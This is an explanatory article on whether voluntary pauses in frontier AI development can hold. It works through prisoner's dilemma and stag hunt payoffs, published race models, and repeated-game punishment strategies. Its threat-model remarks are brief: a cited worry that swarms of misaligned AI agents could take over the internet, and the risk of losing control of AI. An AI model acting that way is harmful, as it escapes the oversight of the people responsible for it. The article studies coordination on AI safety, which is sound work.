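# Voluntary Industry Pauses, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Role of Enforcement

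## Voluntary pauses and the prisoner's dilemma

A voluntary industry pause is an agreement among competing firms to stop a profitable activity for a time, though no law requires it. American distillers kept their advertisements off television this way for decades, and biologists have held back from experiments they thought too risky. Researchers usually study such pauses with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In its best-known game, the prisoner's dilemma, all the parties would be better off if everyone held back, but each does better by carrying on.

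The main current case is artificial intelligence. On July 28, 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, that AI systems could then advance beyond anyone's ability to control them, and that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Experts told Nolan that the companies wanted someone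 neutral to check that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

### Promising, verifying and enforcing

In AI, a pause usually means stopping the development of more capable models. Pacing means developing them more slowly than a firm could, and most of the 2026 proposals are for pacing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause, only the option of one. The incentives are much the same either way, since a firm can cheat on both kinds of commitment equally easily, though pacing is probably harder to check. Either commitment is non-binding if no court or regulator can compel the firm to keep it.

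People who argue about voluntary pauses often fail to distinguish between a promise, its verification and its enforcement. A promise is a statement of what a firm will do. Verification means finding out whether the firm did it. Enforcement means penalizing a firm that did not, whether through a court, a contract or retaliation by rivals. Any of these can exist without the others. For example, a company can let inspectors in and face no penalty for what they find, and a legislature can set a large fine without giving anyone a way to detect violations.

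Amodei's plan separates verification from enforcement fairly clearly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators employee-like access so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this verification step unilaterally. The evaluators can report a broken commitment but cannot fine the company for it. Industry-wide limits on the rate of progress were a separate step, and Amodei wrote that some of the coordination involved was legally difficult and would need government support. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still listed the laws he wanted and Anthropic's voluntary steps under different headings.

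### Two firms and one decision

Two firms, A and B, each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to pause (restraint) or carry on (defection). A firm's payoff is T (the temptation) if it defects alone, R (the reward) if both pause, P (the punishment) if both defect, and S (the sucker's payoff) if it pauses alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. The usual example sets T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

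| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A carries on** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's managers do not know what B will do, so they consider each case. If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by carrying on. If B carries on, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by carrying on. Carrying on is better in both cases, so in game theory terms it strictly dominates pausing. B's managers face the same payoffs and reach the same conclusion, so both firms carry on and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing.

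The game's only equilibrium is for both firms to carry on. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own choice. Shared restraint is not an equilibrium, because either firm can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by carrying on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs. A's managers would therefore reach the same answer even if they knew nothing about B's intentions.

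A payoff covers everything the firm cares about, including safety, so the dilemma can arise without greed. *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that slowing alone could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers carried on. This argument implies that S is low, and it would hold for a company with no interest in profit. T can be high for similar reasons, since leaders who sincerely believe the world is safer with their firm well ahead may prefer racing alone to a shared pause.

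If both firms announce that they will pause, the payoffs in the table do not change, so carrying on is still the better choice for each. This is true even if each firm believes the other. Suppose A's managers think B will keep its word with probability *p*. Pausing is then worth 3*p* to A on average, and carrying on is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*. Carrying on is therefore better by 1 + *p*, which is positive for every *p* and increases as A becomes more confident that B will pause.

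A firm that breaks a promise can lose its reputation or its best researchers, and this changes the payoffs. But in that case the payoffs change because the researchers leave, and their leaving is a form of enforcement.

### Where the game came from

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, where mathematicians worked on military strategy. They wanted to know whether real people end up at the equilibrium, so in January 1950 they had two people play a slightly lopsided version a hundred times for pennies, as Roth (1993) recounts in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*. Equilibrium play would have earned one player nothing and the other 50 cents. Cooperating every time would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They earned 40 cents and 65 cents, well above the equilibrium amounts but well short of what full cooperation would have earned.

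Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against equilibrium as a prediction of behavior. John Nash, the mathematician the concept is named after, disagreed, arguing that a hundred linked rounds are one long game in which players can react to each other's earlier moves. They cannot do this when they make only a single decision.

Later that year, Albert Tucker, a mathematician at Princeton, made up a story about two suspects in separate cells to explain the game to an audience of psychologists at Stanford. In the usual telling, a prosecutor offers each suspect freedom for confessing if the other stays silent. If both confess, both go to prison, though for less time than a silent suspect whose partner confesses. If both stay silent, they get token sentences. The name "prisoner's dilemma" seems to have first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

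Rasmusen (2000), in *Chapter Introductions for "Readings in Games and Information"*, asks whether Flood and Dresher's matrix or Tucker's story matters more. For industrial pauses, it is surely the matrix. Letting the prisoners talk would not solve their problem, though the separate cells in Tucker's story suggest it would. Even if they agreed to stay silent, each would still do better by confessing. AI executives can already talk to one another in public whenever they like.

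### When the problem is trust

Change one number. Let T fall from 5 to 2, and leave the rest alone.

| | B pauses | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A carries on** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

T might fall like this if the firms' leaders came to think that racing ahead alone was dangerous for their own firms too. In his September essay, Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet. A company whose own product did that would soon lose the benefit of its lead.

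If B pauses, A now gets 3 by pausing and 2 by carrying on, so A should pause. If B carries on, A still gets 0 by pausing and 1 by carrying on, so A should carry on. A's best choice depends on what B does, and the game has two equilibria, in which both firms pause or both carry on. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance game. The name "stag hunt" comes from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

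Both firms prefer the equilibrium in which they both pause, but they may both carry on if neither is confident enough that the other will pause. With *p* again standing for the chance that B pauses, pausing is worth 3*p* to A and carrying on is worth 1 + *p*, so pausing is better only when *p* is above one half. If T were 2.5 rather than 2, *p* would have to be above two thirds.

A promise can help here because it can raise *p*. Rasmusen describes "cheap talk" as costless, nonbinding statements that can nonetheless affect the equilibrium, and the stag hunt has a better equilibrium that such talk could help the firms reach. But a firm that plans to carry on also has a reason to promise restraint, since it gets 2 if its rival pauses and 1 if its rival does not. A careful rival will therefore discount the promise.

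Verification avoids this problem. Suppose B can see whether A has really paused before making its own decision. In the stag hunt, A can safely go first because B will see the pause and join it, without any threat of punishment. In the prisoner's dilemma, B will see the pause and carry on anyway, since carrying on gives it 5 and pausing gives it 3. Verification without enforcement can therefore be enough in the stag hunt but nearly useless in the prisoner's dilemma, at least when the firms decide only once.

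### More than two firms

The AI industry has more than two firms, and adding firms makes restraint harder in two ways.

Each developer counts only part of the harm it causes. The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this point famous in 1968 with the example of herdsmen who share a pasture. The owner of an extra cow keeps all the income from it, while all the herdsmen bear the damage to the grass. The incentive to carry on depends on the size of the group. As a hypothetical example, if a developer gains 4 by carrying on and causes harm of 10, spread evenly across all developers, a single developer would bear the whole 10 and would stop. With two developers, each would bear 5 of the harm it causes, which is more than its gain, so it would also stop. With five, each would bear only 2 of its own harm and would be 2 better off by carrying on, whatever the others do. If all five carry on, each ends at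 4 − 10 = −6, whereas a shared pause would have left them at 0. In reality, much of the harm from an AI accident would fall on people outside the industry, so the share that a developer counts is probably even smaller.

In that example, a lone defector does limited damage. If four firms pause and one does not, the four lose 2 each, which is far better than −6. But in some dilemmas, one defector can spoil the result for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lake that a single polluter would ruin. If five firms play the stag hunt above and one holdout is enough to leave every pausing firm with 0, a firm should pause only if it thinks there is a better than even chance that all four others will. If it treats their decisions as independent, it has to be about 84% sure of each one. With ten firms, the figure is about 93%.

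A lone holdout may also end up better off than under shared restraint, and leave the others worse off than if nobody had held back. The philosopher Philip Pettit has drawn attention to such dilemmas, giving the example of disarmament, where the one party that keeps its weapons can subjugate the rest.

Whether an AI pause resembles the pasture, the lake or disarmament depends on disputed facts about the technology. If risk grows with the number of companies racing, a pause that covers most of them helps considerably. If one runaway system is enough for a catastrophe, or if the leader takes the whole market, a pause that leaves out one strong competitor may help very little. Anthropic seems to lean toward the pessimistic view. In June 2026, its condition for a pause, quoted in Fortune (2026), was that several well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop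 under the same conditions. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called this a form of arms control.

### Which game?

Journalists and analysts have mostly said that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, but their descriptions do not establish this. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. In the letters above, R is greater than P and P is greater than S, which is also true in a stag hunt. The two games differ in whether T is greater than R, that is, whether a lab would keep going if it knew for certain that all the others had stopped.

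Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations comes closer to that comparison. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin also writes of "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", but explains it by saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. If assurance is all they lack, they are in a stag hunt. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have seen the situation similarly when he signed *Pacing the Frontier*. He wrote that the statement helps establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of the possible need to coordinate and knows that the others know it too. Common knowledge can make cooperation possible in a stag hunt, but it does not help when each player's best choice is to defect regardless of what the others do.

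These statements are fairly weak evidence, however. Firms in a true prisoner's dilemma would also welcome rules that bound everybody, since such rules would raise each firm's payoff from 1 to 3. And a firm that planned to defect would still say it was willing to pause if the others did. The firms' financial interests suggest a high T. Martin notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that the likely market reaction was a strong incentive not to slow down.

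The firms may also face different payoffs. Suppose that T is 2 for A and 5 for B. A would join a pause that held, but B will carry on whatever A does. If A's managers know this, they will carry on too, because 1 is better than 0. One firm with a strong enough temptation can therefore undo a pause that its rival wants. Which game are the firms at the frontier in? Where it is the prisoner's dilemma, what would make restraint the better choice for each of them?

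## Models of a single decision to pause or race

Researchers have tried to find out which game describes AI by building models in which the payoffs follow from a few facts about the technology, such as how much the winner gains and how likely a disaster is. In the models below, each player decides once. The AI race is a prisoner's dilemma in some of these models but not in others, mostly because they differ in their assumptions about who suffers if AI goes wrong and whether one reckless developer is enough to cause the harm.

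### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how careful to be. A team's score is its skill minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's care, a number between 0 and 1, is also the probability that its AI is safe. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth between 0 and 1, depending on the level of enmity between teams. At zero enmity a team does not mind who wins, and at full enmity a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

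The teams in this model cannot pause; they only decide how much to skimp on safety. The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster in equilibrium when skill varies between 0 and 2.

| | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

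More teams and more enmity between them make disaster more likely, as expected. Surprisingly, so does knowing each other's skill. If everyone's skill is public, a team with a narrow lead knows that the runner-up could overtake it by cutting corners, so it cuts corners itself until the runner-up could no longer gain by doing so. If teams know only their own skill, the weakest ones take the biggest risks, but they seldom win, so those risks seldom lead to disaster.

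This result complicates verifying a pause, since inspectors who check whether a lab has stopped may also reveal how far it has got. But it depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the slightest lead is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relaxed that assumption in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. Otherwise it helps on balance, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. Both models deal with information about skill, not about whether a rival has kept a promise, and the teams in them make no promises.

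### RAND's race between two countries

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, modeled two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. One country is certain to get there first. It receives a payoff A, and the other receives a smaller payoff B from adopting the technology later. (A and B are payoffs here, and no longer the names of firms.)

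Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of developing AGI first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a cost c, which covers accidents, misuse and war. Since both countries keep developing AGI even at the baseline pace, restraint in this model is closer to pacing than to a pause. A country's own payoffs are as follows.

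| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Country holds back** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Country accelerates** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival accelerates, the country suffers c whatever it does, so c does not affect its decision. Accelerating raises its chance of being first from x to one half, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). This is always positive, so the country should accelerate.

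If the rival holds back, accelerating raises the country's chance from one half to 1 − x. This gain is again worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating now also brings on the cost c. If the gain is worth more than c, the country does better by accelerating whatever the rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is worth less, the country does better by holding back when the rival does, and the game is a stag hunt.

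With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain from accelerating is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the boundary is at c = 16. Here are the payoffs on either side of it.

| | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 10 | 66 | 60 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| c = 30 | 46 | 60 | 30 | 14 | Stag hunt |

However large c is, restraint is never the better reply to a rival that races. This follows from the assumption that one racer is enough to bring on the whole cost. Even at c = 1,000, two countries that each expected the other to race would both race.

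### From countries to firms

Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and companies follow. The same algebra works for two companies, but the numbers would probably differ. A firm that comes second might go bankrupt, and setting B = 0 raises the boundary in the example from 16 to 20. A firm also bears less of the damage. If accelerating does 30 units of damage to a country and its leading firm bears only half of that, the governments (c = 30) are in a stag hunt while the firms (c = 15) are in a prisoner's dilemma. However, two firms in the same country have a government that could bind them both, which two countries do not.

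*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends a larger share of those resources on speed, and the race becomes more dangerous. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago News that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it was in the market, so it might as well compete and hope to win. For the same reason, c drops out of RAND's model when the rival accelerates.

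In these models, however, if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Competitors would not respond this way in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They do in these models because speed is a matter of degree, and a firm that spends on safety is at less of a disadvantage when its rival is slower.

### The case that racing dominates

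Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He thought a safety treaty "fanciful" because any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. In a tight race, each government would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would fear that the other was about to do so.

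Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety campaigners, gave a sharper version of this argument in 2026. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without firing them and can fire back if attacked. In Ash's view, AGI allows neither, because building it and using it are the same act, and a country that has kept its promise not to build it has nothing to retaliate with. If a rival builds AGI in secret and manages to control it, that country has lost for good. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only for someone who puts the chance of disaster "well north of 50%".

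Both arguments are strongest if a secret breakout would be easy and final. In that case, a pause needs more than good intentions on both sides. But neither argument shows that a country would want to break a pause that its rival was keeping. That depends on how bad a disaster would be compared with how good winning would be.

### Weighing victory against disaster

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a reply to Ash that a philosophy teacher posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, makes this comparison explicit. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get 0. If one side wins the race, it loses control of its AI with probability q, and both sides get −D. Otherwise, the winner gets W and the loser gets −W. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so W and −W cancel out on average and only the risk of disaster remains.

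| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0 | −(1 − q)W − qD |
| **Race** | (1 − q)W − qD | −qD |

If the rival races, racing is better than pausing by (1 − q)W. If the rival pauses, racing is better only when (1 − q)W > qD, which means q < W/(W + D). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when q is below this threshold and a stag hunt when q is above it.

Ash's 50% threshold is therefore correct for someone who thinks disaster is exactly as bad as victory is good. If disaster is 9 times as bad, the game changes at a 10% risk of disaster. At 99 times, it changes at 1%. The philosophy teacher considers a ratio of 9 fairly conservative, since disaster means losing control of the future and probably extinction. The teacher also notes that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

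One commenter on the post thought W might be much larger than this suggests, because getting superintelligence soon could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. The author conceded that the heads of AI companies might well think this way. Such a leader could have a D/W ratio close to 1, which would again give Ash's 50%.

### How sure a side must be of its rival

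In a stag hunt, the post's author writes, the hard part of a treaty is verification and assurance, and the model gives the amount of assurance required. Let *p* again be the chance that the rival pauses. If it does, a side that pauses is better off by qD − (1 − q)W than if it had raced. If it does not, a side that pauses is worse off by (1 − q)W. Pausing is the better bet when

*p*[qD − (1 − q)W] ≥ (1 − *p*)(1 − q)W,

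which simplifies to *p* ≥ (1 − q)W/(qD). With D = 9W, it gives these figures.

| Chance of disaster (q) | Confidence needed that the rival will pause (*p*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 12% | 81% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

At 12% the game is already a stag hunt, but a firm that thinks its rival is 75% likely to pause should still race. At 20%, a 50% chance that the rival will pause is enough to justify pausing.

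The author notes that the crossover between the two games does not depend on how bad it is to lose, and takes this to answer Ash's worry about losing. This answers only part of the worry, because the confidence a side needs to pause does depend on how bad losing is. With D = 9W and q = 20%, the required *p* rises from 44% to about 62% if losing is three times as bad as winning is good. It rises to 80% if losing to the rival is as bad as the disaster itself, as under full enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Someone who dreads the rival's victory as much as Aschenbrenner does could accept that the game is a stag hunt and still reasonably race.

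### Racing and having a reason to race

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, has argued for years against describing AI development as an arms race. She wrote in TIME in 2023 that one of the parties in a classic arms race can at least get ahead and win, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself. She compared developers to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully, but one person reasons that he would sprint more carefully than Bob, and that Bob might be about to sprint.

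*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) answers the objection that companies are plainly racing by imagining chess champions who play furiously at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their behavior does not make the event a chess tournament. Similarly, cities hauling wooden horses through their gates as fast as they can may be making a terrible mistake.

Grace is right that a race does not prove that racing is in the firms' interest. This matters a great deal when a company defends the risks it takes by saying it has no choice. But whether a pause would last depends on the payoffs as the firms' leaders see them. If they wrongly believe that T is greater than R, they will break a pause as surely as if they were right. Unlike leaders in a true prisoner's dilemma, however, they might be persuaded that they are better off keeping the pause.

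### When one racer is enough

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models two companies or countries deciding whether to let AI design its own successors. Starting this process is worth 1 to whoever starts it and causes each player an expected damage of r. The resulting game depends on whether the damage adds up to 2r if both start, or stays at r because the technology is either fatal or harmless no matter how many try it.

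| Expected damage r | If the risks add up | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race and are glad of it | Both race and are glad of it |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race and are glad of it |
| Above 1 | Each holds back whatever the other does | Stag hunt |

Conitzer expects the truth to be somewhere in between. If the second racer adds a fifth as much damage as the first, the game is a stag hunt for r between 1 and 5. When r is above 5, each player should hold back even if the other does not.

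To illustrate the stag hunt, Conitzer imagines two neighbors who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Either neighbor's candles would burn it down, so if one lights candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. Both lighting candles is therefore an equilibrium, but a crazy one. Conitzer's best guess is that people would end up there out of habit, because they used to light tiny candles and the shop now sells only huge ones. If AI developers are in this position, they race mainly because everyone expects racing to continue. A public agreement could change that expectation without changing anyone's payoffs.

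Restraint looks better still in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), where a state that "pauses" takes maximum precautions but can still win. Each state that pauses therefore makes a safe outcome more likely, even if its rival races. In the model, a racer that wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time. Suppose two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Both then race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 each pauses regardless of what the other does.

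When states are unequal, one can pause while the other races. If one state has an 88% chance of winning when both are equally cautious, and a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader is likely to win anyway and would rather win safely, while the laggard can catch up only by racing. It may therefore be easier to persuade the leading company to slow down than to persuade the company just behind it.

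### Who bears the disaster

The case for a stag hunt depends on the decision-maker suffering from the disaster. Grace observed in TIME that a developer's payoffs can differ from society's, since most people hardly care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a lot. A company's shareholders can also lose no more than they have invested. If a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good for society, but a firm counts only a third of the harm, the disaster is only 3 times as bad as winning is good for the firm, and its crossover rises from 10% to 25%. At a 15% risk, the firm would want to cheat on a pause that was in everyone else's interest.

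The share of the harm that a firm can ignore depends on the kind of disaster. A firm might escape most of the harm from a cyberattack on a foreign hospital system, but it could not escape extinction. This is why people who fear extinction tend to see the decision to pause or race as a stag hunt, while those who fear large accidents tend to see it as a prisoner's dilemma.

The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* defends racing using minimax regret, a rule that chooses the action whose worst possible regret is smallest and doesn't require exact probabilities. It argues that a country that pauses risks permanent subordination, while a country caught cheating risks only sanctions or a military strike. A commenter objected that a country that cheats also loses if it loses control of its AI.

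That objection can reverse the result. A racer's worst regret is D, which it feels if its rival paused. If AI is equally controllable whoever builds it, a pauser's worst regret is 2W, the difference between losing the race and winning it. The rule then favors pausing whenever D is more than twice W. But if a side thinks its own AI could be safe where its rival's would not be, its worst regret from pausing is W + D, and the rule favors racing again. Grace's sprinter on the ice, who trusts himself more than he trusts Bob, reasons this way.

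### Whether the winner takes all

If coming second is nearly as good as coming first, there is little reason to race. In the RAND example, raising B from 20 to 80 lowers the boundary from c = 16 to c = 4, so a much smaller risk is enough to turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. If B were greater than A, holding back would be the better choice in every case. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may be more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models, which would suggest a high B for China.

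In Roussel and colleagues' model, reducing the winner's advantage by 30% lowers the boundaries for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Aschenbrenner and Ash rely on the prize being both large and permanent. A company that expected its rivals to copy its advances within a few months would have much less reason to break a pause, though it might still do so for a few months of extra revenue.

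### Whether rivals agree about the risk

The countries in RAND's model share one assessment of the risks, and both sides in the LessWrong model use the same q, but real competitors may disagree. If D = 9W again, and one firm puts the chance of disaster at 20% while the other puts it at 5%, the less worried firm will race because its estimate is below the 10% crossover. Once the more worried firm knows this, it should race too, since its expected payoff is −1.8W if it races and −2.6W if it pauses alone.

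Two pessimistic firms may race merely because each suspects the other of optimism. Suppose each thinks there is a 25% chance that the other is an optimist who will race, so neither can be more than 75% confident of a shared pause. If both put the risk from racing at 20%, each needs only 44% confidence to pause, and the pause can survive. If both put it at 12%, each needs 81%, so both will race, although each would have paused if it had known what the other believed.

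Public statements do little to remove such suspicions. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sam Altman of OpenAI has called the risk "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "non-negligible". Either description could come from a leader who puts the risk at 5% or from one who puts it at 20%.

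## Models of repeated decisions

AI companies decide every few months how fast to develop their systems, so a company that catches a rival breaking a pause can respond by ending its own. It could not do this if it decided only once. Game theorists have worked out fairly precisely when the threat of this response is enough to sustain a pause without a regulator.

### The threat of renewed racing

Suppose two firms play the basic prisoner's dilemma (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) in every period, with no fixed end. Each follows a strategy called grim trigger, pausing as long as both firms have always paused and carrying on forever once either has not. Firms value later payoffs less, so each multiplies next period's payoff by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which is higher for more patient firms.

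Keeping the pause brings R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. Breaking it brings T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the pause is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the basic payoffs, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, keeping the pause is worth 30 and breaking it is worth 14.

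S, the payoff to a firm that pauses while its rival carries on, does not appear in this condition. Anthropic's worry about slowing down alone concerns S, so it is not a reason to break a pause that the others are keeping. S matters when a firm first decides whether to trust its rival. Suppose each firm chooses at the outset between grim trigger and always carrying on, again at δ = 0.9.

| | B follows grim trigger | B always carries on |
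|---|---|---|
| **A follows grim trigger** | 30, 30 | 9, 14 |
| **A always carries on** | 14, 9 | 10, 10 |

Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A firm that tries a pause loses only 1 if its rival races and gains 16 if its rival reciprocates. It should therefore try a pause if it sees at least a 6% chance that the rival will do the same.

The general result is the folk theorem, which Abraham and colleagues draw on in their RAND report. Under this theorem, fear of later punishment can sustain cooperation if a game has no known end and the players care enough about the future. But many other outcomes are also possible under the same conditions, including racing forever, so the theorem shows that a pause could last but doesn't show that firms will manage to start one.

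Grim trigger is also harsher than it needs to be. The firm that punishes gets 1 instead of 3, so after a lapse both firms would prefer to forgive and resume the pause, and a firm that expects forgiveness has little reason not to cheat. A shorter punishment is more credible. At δ = 0.9, two periods of renewed racing are enough to outweigh the gain from cheating once.

### Slow detection and decisive leads

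So far, the rival has noticed cheating within one period. If it takes *k* periods to notice and respond, the cheat collects T for *k* periods instead of one, and the condition becomes

δ^*k* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With a detection lag of four periods, δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, or about 0.84. With a lag of eight, it must be at least about 0.92.

How demanding this condition is depends on how long a period lasts. For a firm that values next year's profits at 90% of this year's, cheating becomes profitable only if punishment comes more than six and a half years later. This assumes that the betrayed firm can still punish the cheat after that long, which may not be true if AI gives its owner a lasting advantage.

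Suppose that in each period there is a 50% chance that someone gains a decisive lead and the game ends. A firm with a discount factor of 0.9 then has an effective discount factor of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, because next period's payoff arrives only half the time. This is below the 0.5 needed for restraint, so restraint fails even though the firms are as patient as before.

This calculation assumes that the chance of a decisive lead is the same whether or not the firms keep the pause, which might be true if the likely winner is an outsider that never joined. If only a firm that cheats can gain such a lead, whether cheating pays depends on what the lead is worth. Suppose a firm that cheats has an even chance of a decisive lead next period, and otherwise the firms race forever. At δ = 0.9, cheating pays only if the lead is worth more than about 46, or one and a half times as much as keeping the pause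 forever. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence would think the lead is worth far more.

### A known last day

Suppose two firms agree to pause for exactly ten months. In the tenth month there is no future cooperation left to protect, so both break the pause. Both know this in the ninth month, so pausing then would not earn them any later cooperation, and they break the pause in that month too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month. As Abraham and colleagues note, a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect in every round.

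In theory, a pause that lasts until some condition is met is more likely to hold than one with a fixed end date, provided nobody can predict when the condition will be met. In practice, cooperation may not unravel as far as the theory predicts. The two players in Flood and Dresher's experiment earned well above the equilibrium amounts over a hundred rounds. In a stag hunt the problem does not arise, because each firm prefers to pause even on the last day if it expects the other to.

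### Price wars without cheating

Firms often cannot see what their rivals are doing and have to infer it from noisy signals. In 1984, the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled this problem using a cartel whose members agree to limit production but observe only the market price. The price falls when a member secretly produces more than agreed, but it also falls when demand is weak, and the firms cannot tell which has happened.

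Their solution is a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, every firm returns to competitive production for a set number of periods, and then they all cut output again. Price wars therefore break out even though nobody has cheated and every firm can work that out. The firms have to raise production anyway, because cheating would become safe if they ignored low prices.

Suppose the firms face the basic payoffs, a false alarm goes off in 10% of periods when both are pausing, and an alarm goes off in 60% of periods when one of them cheats. At δ = 0.9, four periods of racing after each alarm are enough to deter cheating, but three are not. With four, the pause is worth about 25 to each firm, compared with 30 if there were no false alarms. Racing forever after the first alarm would also deter cheating but would reduce the value of the pause to about 20.5.

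For AI companies, the equivalent of a low price might be a rival's surprisingly good model. It could come from a secret training run or from a clever idea that didn't break any promise. If AI companies behaved like Green and Porter's cartel, occasional bursts of racing would be part of how the pause worked, and an outside observer might mistake them for its collapse.

### When one breakthrough ends the game

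Abraham and colleagues also built a repeated version of their race between two countries. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and each country collects an interim return on its AI investments. Once AGI arrives, the game ends with the payoffs of their single-decision model. If each country must choose one pace and stick to it, holding back is the better reply to a rival that holds back when

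((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F,

where C is the interim return when both hold back and F is the return from accelerating alone. The left side is the net gain from accelerating when AGI arrives, weighted by how soon that is likely to be.

If the interim returns equal the basic payoffs in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example (A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10), restraint fails whatever *p* is, because accelerating alone gives a higher payoff both before AGI and when it arrives. But if the countries can respond to each other with grim trigger, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 61%. A country that breaks away gains only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Otherwise, both race from then on and eventually bear the cost c.

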